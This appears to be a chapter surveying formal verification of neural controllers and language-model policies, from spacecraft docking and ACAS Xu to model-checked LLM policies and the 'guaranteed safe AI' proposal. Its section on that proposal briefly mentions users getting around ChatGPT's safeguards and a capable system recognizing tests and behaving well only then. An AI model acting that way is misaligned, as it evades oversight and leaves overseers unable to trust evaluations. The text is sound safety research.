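Mandal and colleagues tried this on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. It must stay below a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. Ordinary training often produced policies that docked reliably but broke the limit. One network with two layers of 32 units docked in all of its 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them.

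The basic method produced a certificate in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, and that was for the smallest starting area. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V in advance for all goal and unsafe states, so that the network had less to learn. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, but not for 4 metres.

To cover a larger starting area, they chained several certificates. The first policy brings the spacecraft from a small area to the dock. Each additional policy only has to bring it from a larger area into the one the previous certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took a little over nine hours to produce. The networks were small, with two layers of 20 units for each policy and two of 30 for each certificate.

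The docking guarantee gives no useful limit on how long docking takes. V only had to drop by ε = 10⁻⁷ per step, so it could take up to ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulation, most of the larger networks docked in 50 to 60 steps.

If the loop runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the policy is safe. The network for V may be too small, the training may have gone badly, or the policy may be unsafe. Better training examples can help. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) compares random sampling with computing whole unsafe regions as ways to find states that violate a certificate's conditions. Computing the regions produced a verified certificate in fewer rounds of training, especially on the harder problems.

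Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates still require verification, but they change what it involves. The verifier now has to analyze two networks and needs an accurate model of how the system moves.

### Aircraft and cars

The most widely studied large case is ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. According to the slides *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, researchers have verified about 50 safety properties of its neural networks. One is that the system gives no warning if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

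Each property covers a whole region of continuous inputs, which no list of states could do. But even 50 such properties don't prove that the aircraft never collide, because each concerns a single decision. Genin and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties, along with the huge number of states and actions. They still ask whether anyone can verify the safety of such a system even in principle.

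A proof about whole runs needs equations of motion, which are another possible source of error. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover to derive safety conditions for a car from a formal model, then checks two neural networks against them, which took 3.6 and 1.9 hours. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car down. In the simulator's default configuration, it only lowers a target speed by one step, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 and its target is 20, "braking" lowers the target to 15, and the car accelerates. The guarantees therefore apply to the written specification but not to the simulator in its default configuration.

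## How far do the results carry over to language models and larger AI systems?

An exact check also works on a large language model if the model faces only a short list of states. A language model is a neural network that generates text, and it can act as a policy if someone describes the state in words and asks for a move. On the lake without slipping, an engineer could do this for the eight critical cells and compare the answers with the safe action sets. If all eight moves were safe, and the model always gave the same answer to the same question, the proof would be as strong as the one for the small network. The model's billions of weights would not matter, because the check uses only its answers.

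### Language models on slippery ice

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC so that a language model can take the place of the trained policy. It runs the usual reachability check, but it gets the action for each state in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the state into a prompt. On the lake, the prompt describes the grid, the holes, the goal, the four moves and the slipping. It ends with the player's position and a request for the name of one action.
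2. The language model answers.
3. A parser looks for a valid action in the answer. If it finds none, it falls back on a default action or reports an error.

The policy is the combination

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

where I is the encoder, f the language model and O the parser. A result therefore holds for one wording of the prompt and one parser. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which needs a new check.

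Gross and colleagues ran five small open models on an ordinary computer and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of a violation, with the number of reachable states in brackets:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
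| Llama 3.2 | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

A player who picked every move at random on this ice would fall in about 98.6% of the time, so four of the five language models did hardly better than chance. Mistral never fell in. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which fits only the policy of always answering "up" in the top row. Mistral's policy therefore has the deterministic certificate that is possible on slippery ice, but it never reaches the goal.

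The zeros for the taxi should be read with the same caution. The prompt gives the taxi's position and fuel but leaves out the passengers, and it offers only the four moves. Under this prompt, the taxi can keep its tank filled without having to pick anyone up. DeepSeek-R1 also gave two answers without a valid action in a chain of only six states, so its perfect result depends partly on actions chosen by the parser's fallback rule.

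These results are weak evidence about language models in general. The language models tested were small, the baselines had learned by trial and error in the same environments, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts. They wanted to show that the check is possible, and they did, but it is slow. Llama 3.2 needed about a second per state in the stock market, compared with three milliseconds per state for COOL-MC's collision model. At one second per state, checking a model with a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake.

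### The fixed seed

A language model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "down" one time and "left" the next. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to make the answers repeatable. This turns the model into a deterministic policy, but the proof covers only the answers produced with that seed, not those the same model would give with another.

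Checking the sampled policy would have required the token probabilities, which Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used models that provide these probabilities. They treat the text so far as the state and build a Markov chain of possible continuations. Every token with a probability of at least 0.5% gets its own next state. The remaining probability goes into a common pool that they don't explore further, and very unlikely or overlong texts end there too.

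The unexplored probability limits what the check can prove. If the chain reaches a correct answer with probability 0.90 and leaves 0.04 unexplored, the model's true probability of answering correctly is between 0.90 and 0.94. If the chain reaches a forbidden answer with probability 0, with the same 0.04 unexplored, the true probability of the forbidden answer can be anything up to 0.04. As Spieker and colleagues point out, a nonzero result proves that a violation exists, but a zero doesn't rule one out.

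The main test case was a small language model that plans how to manufacture a part. It has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and there are 7,840 possible parts, so a program could list every input. One version got every plan in the test set right when it always chose the most likely token, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that this method would never produce. In versions trained on very little data, the most likely of these plans put the manufacturing steps in a forbidden order.

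As with a small network, a deterministic certificate therefore requires either greedy decoding or a component that removes the unsafe answers before the draw.

### Language models that write the policy

In most later work with newer models, the language model writes a small policy once instead of choosing each action, and a model checker then verifies the policy.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write the weights of small networks directly as numbers, without any training. This is possible because two ReLU units can express an exact rule about a whole number. For the lake, with cells numbered from 0 to 15, the expression

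ReLU(pos − 5) − ReLU(pos − 6)

is 0 when the player is in cell 5 or below and 1 from cell 6 on. A network can combine such steps into rules like "in cell 6, move left".

Each of the two language models wrote three networks for each of three environments, and all 18 networks were optimal on the first attempt. The environments had at most 16,496 states. The models may have seen these public benchmarks during training, which would make their success less impressive but wouldn't weaken the proofs.

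The check has to come last because revising a network can break a requirement that it used to meet. In one example, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. DeepSeek's first network met this requirement with probability 1, though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Gross then showed DeepSeek where the network's choices weren't optimal. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states, but it met the requirement with probability 0 because it made at least one of its remaining mistakes on the taxi's route. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

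This arrangement also makes checks repeatable. Gross notes that a cloud service may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should always select the most likely token. A finished network does not change, so an auditor can check it as often as they like.

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write lists of rules instead. A typical rule allows any move that brings the player closer to the next goal, doesn't hit a wall, and can't slip into the path of a moving obstacle. The same list can run on maps of different sizes, but the system checks it on each new map before using it. If the list fails, the system tries another from its library or has the language model write a new one.

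Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 91% of random test grids of up to 20 × 20 cells, and policies trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77%. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new one took more than 13 minutes. On Pac-Man games of 50 and 100 moves, no method produced a policy that passed. The requirement was very tight, since even the best possible policy would have passed by less than one percentage point at 50 moves.

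A policy can pass in these experiments and still carry some risk. For example, the player had to avoid the moving obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7. People also wrote the vocabulary for the rules, such as "closer" and "risky". Arya and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only relative to exact models of the environment.

### An agent with tools and a long memory

In all these experiments, the policy chooses from a short list of actions based on the current state, in a fully specified environment. Companies use language models as agents that run commands, read files and web pages, and keep the results in a long context, the text the model receives before each answer.

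The agent's context serves as its memory, so a program would have to check it as part of the state. Suppose that each command can return one of only ten results, and that the agent's next choice may depend on all the results so far. After ten commands there are ten billion possible histories. Checking the agent's next choice for every history would take more than 300 years at one second each. Free text allows far more possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens.

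The methods that cover many inputs at once don't fill this gap, because they took minutes or hours on networks with a few dozen units per layer and need a precise description of the inputs and of what each action does.

No such description exists for an agent with tools. An engineer can label all 44 moves on the lake, but an agent's action can be any command it can type. Whether deleting a folder is unsafe depends on what the folder contains and whether anyone has a copy, and the effects of an email depend on who reads it.

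Narrow guarantees are still possible. An operating system can block every attempt to write outside one folder, whatever the language model outputs. This blocking software is a shield, and an engineer can try to prove it correct without analyzing the model. But the proof wouldn't cover permitted actions, so the model could still put wrong figures into a file it is allowed to edit.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

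Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to the most capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

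In the lake environment, the map and the slipping rule are the world model, "never enter a hole" is the specification, and the program that checks the cells is the verifier.

Besides deterministic certificates, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with more computation. They are stricter about the world model, which has to cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

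They mainly argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

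Dalrymple and colleagues count a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as part of the same family. That paper goes further in proposing that computer hardware run only programs that come with a proof that they obey the safety rules, on the grounds that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives what he calls a toy example of how a proof about a neural network might work. A network learns to add numbers, another program extracts the learned method as Python code, and a verification tool proves that this code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. He also proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless its developer can give quantitative safety bounds, just as a company may not sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their bounds from trials on patients,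 however, so the comparison supports numerical limits on risk more than it supports formal proofs.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and protects people only as far as the model matches the world. A proof that a spacecraft's landing software has no bugs doesn't prove that the spacecraft will land safely, because a sensor may fail or the ground may be rougher than expected. Some of the most feared dangers, such as a new virus, depend on processes nobody can model precisely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one such proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted in this way couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

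Writing the specification is a second difficulty. Unlike addition, "harm" has no exact definition that a program could check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalize. They suggest definitions tailored to a particular use, or several specifications at once in case one is wrong.

Supporters can fairly answer one version of the objection by pointing out that engineers can design systems with verification in mind, so nobody needs to verify an arbitrary AI system. An untrusted AI could propose a design together with a proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design. The experiments with written networks and rule lists follow nearly the same pattern, except that the checker has to do all the proving itself. DeepSeek and Claude didn't need to be reliable in those experiments, because the system rejected whatever failed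 the check.

The method works in a grid environment because the checker has a complete model of it. The same method could prove that a program never reveals a secret key, which is a claim about the program's own behaviour. To prove that the program never harms any other system, the checker would also need a description of all those systems.

Supporters can respond to gaps in the model by making it more cautious, so that it includes everything that might happen. But this can leave few actions that count as safe. The vehicle with unreliable brakes was safe only at a standstill, and a similarly cautious model of biology might rule out almost every experiment.

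In 2026, Delgrange still described learned, verifiable world models as a research agenda. The proposed agent would learn a model from experience and track where that model is reliable. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

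Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write the world model itself, as a program for a model checker, and revise it when the checker finds a fault. The checker can detect contradictions within the program and violations of the specification, but detecting that a warehouse model omits the forklifts requires observing the warehouse.

### Which part fails first?

In a closed world such as a grid, the verifier is the first thing to fail as the environment grows. Adding obstacles adds states, but the rules of the game stay short and "never collide" keeps its meaning. In Pac-Man games of 100 moves, PRISM could no longer build the full model, but it could still check the 14.1 million states that remained once a rule list had restricted the choices. A simple policy can therefore postpone this failure.

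Engineers can't write a complete world model for a system that acts outside a closed world. They can still set a rule such as "never write outside this folder" and find software to enforce it, but they can't list what will happen after an agent sends an email or installs a program. If the aim is to prevent harm in general, they can't write a complete specification either. Even in the grid experiments, the specifications captured only part of what a user wants, as the taxi without passengers shows.

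The loss of the world model is the more dangerous of these failures because it is hard to notice. When a verifier runs out of time or memory, it returns no certificate, so the engineer knows the question is still open. But if its world model is incomplete, it can wrongly return "yes", as it could for the simulated car that sometimes sped up when told to brake.
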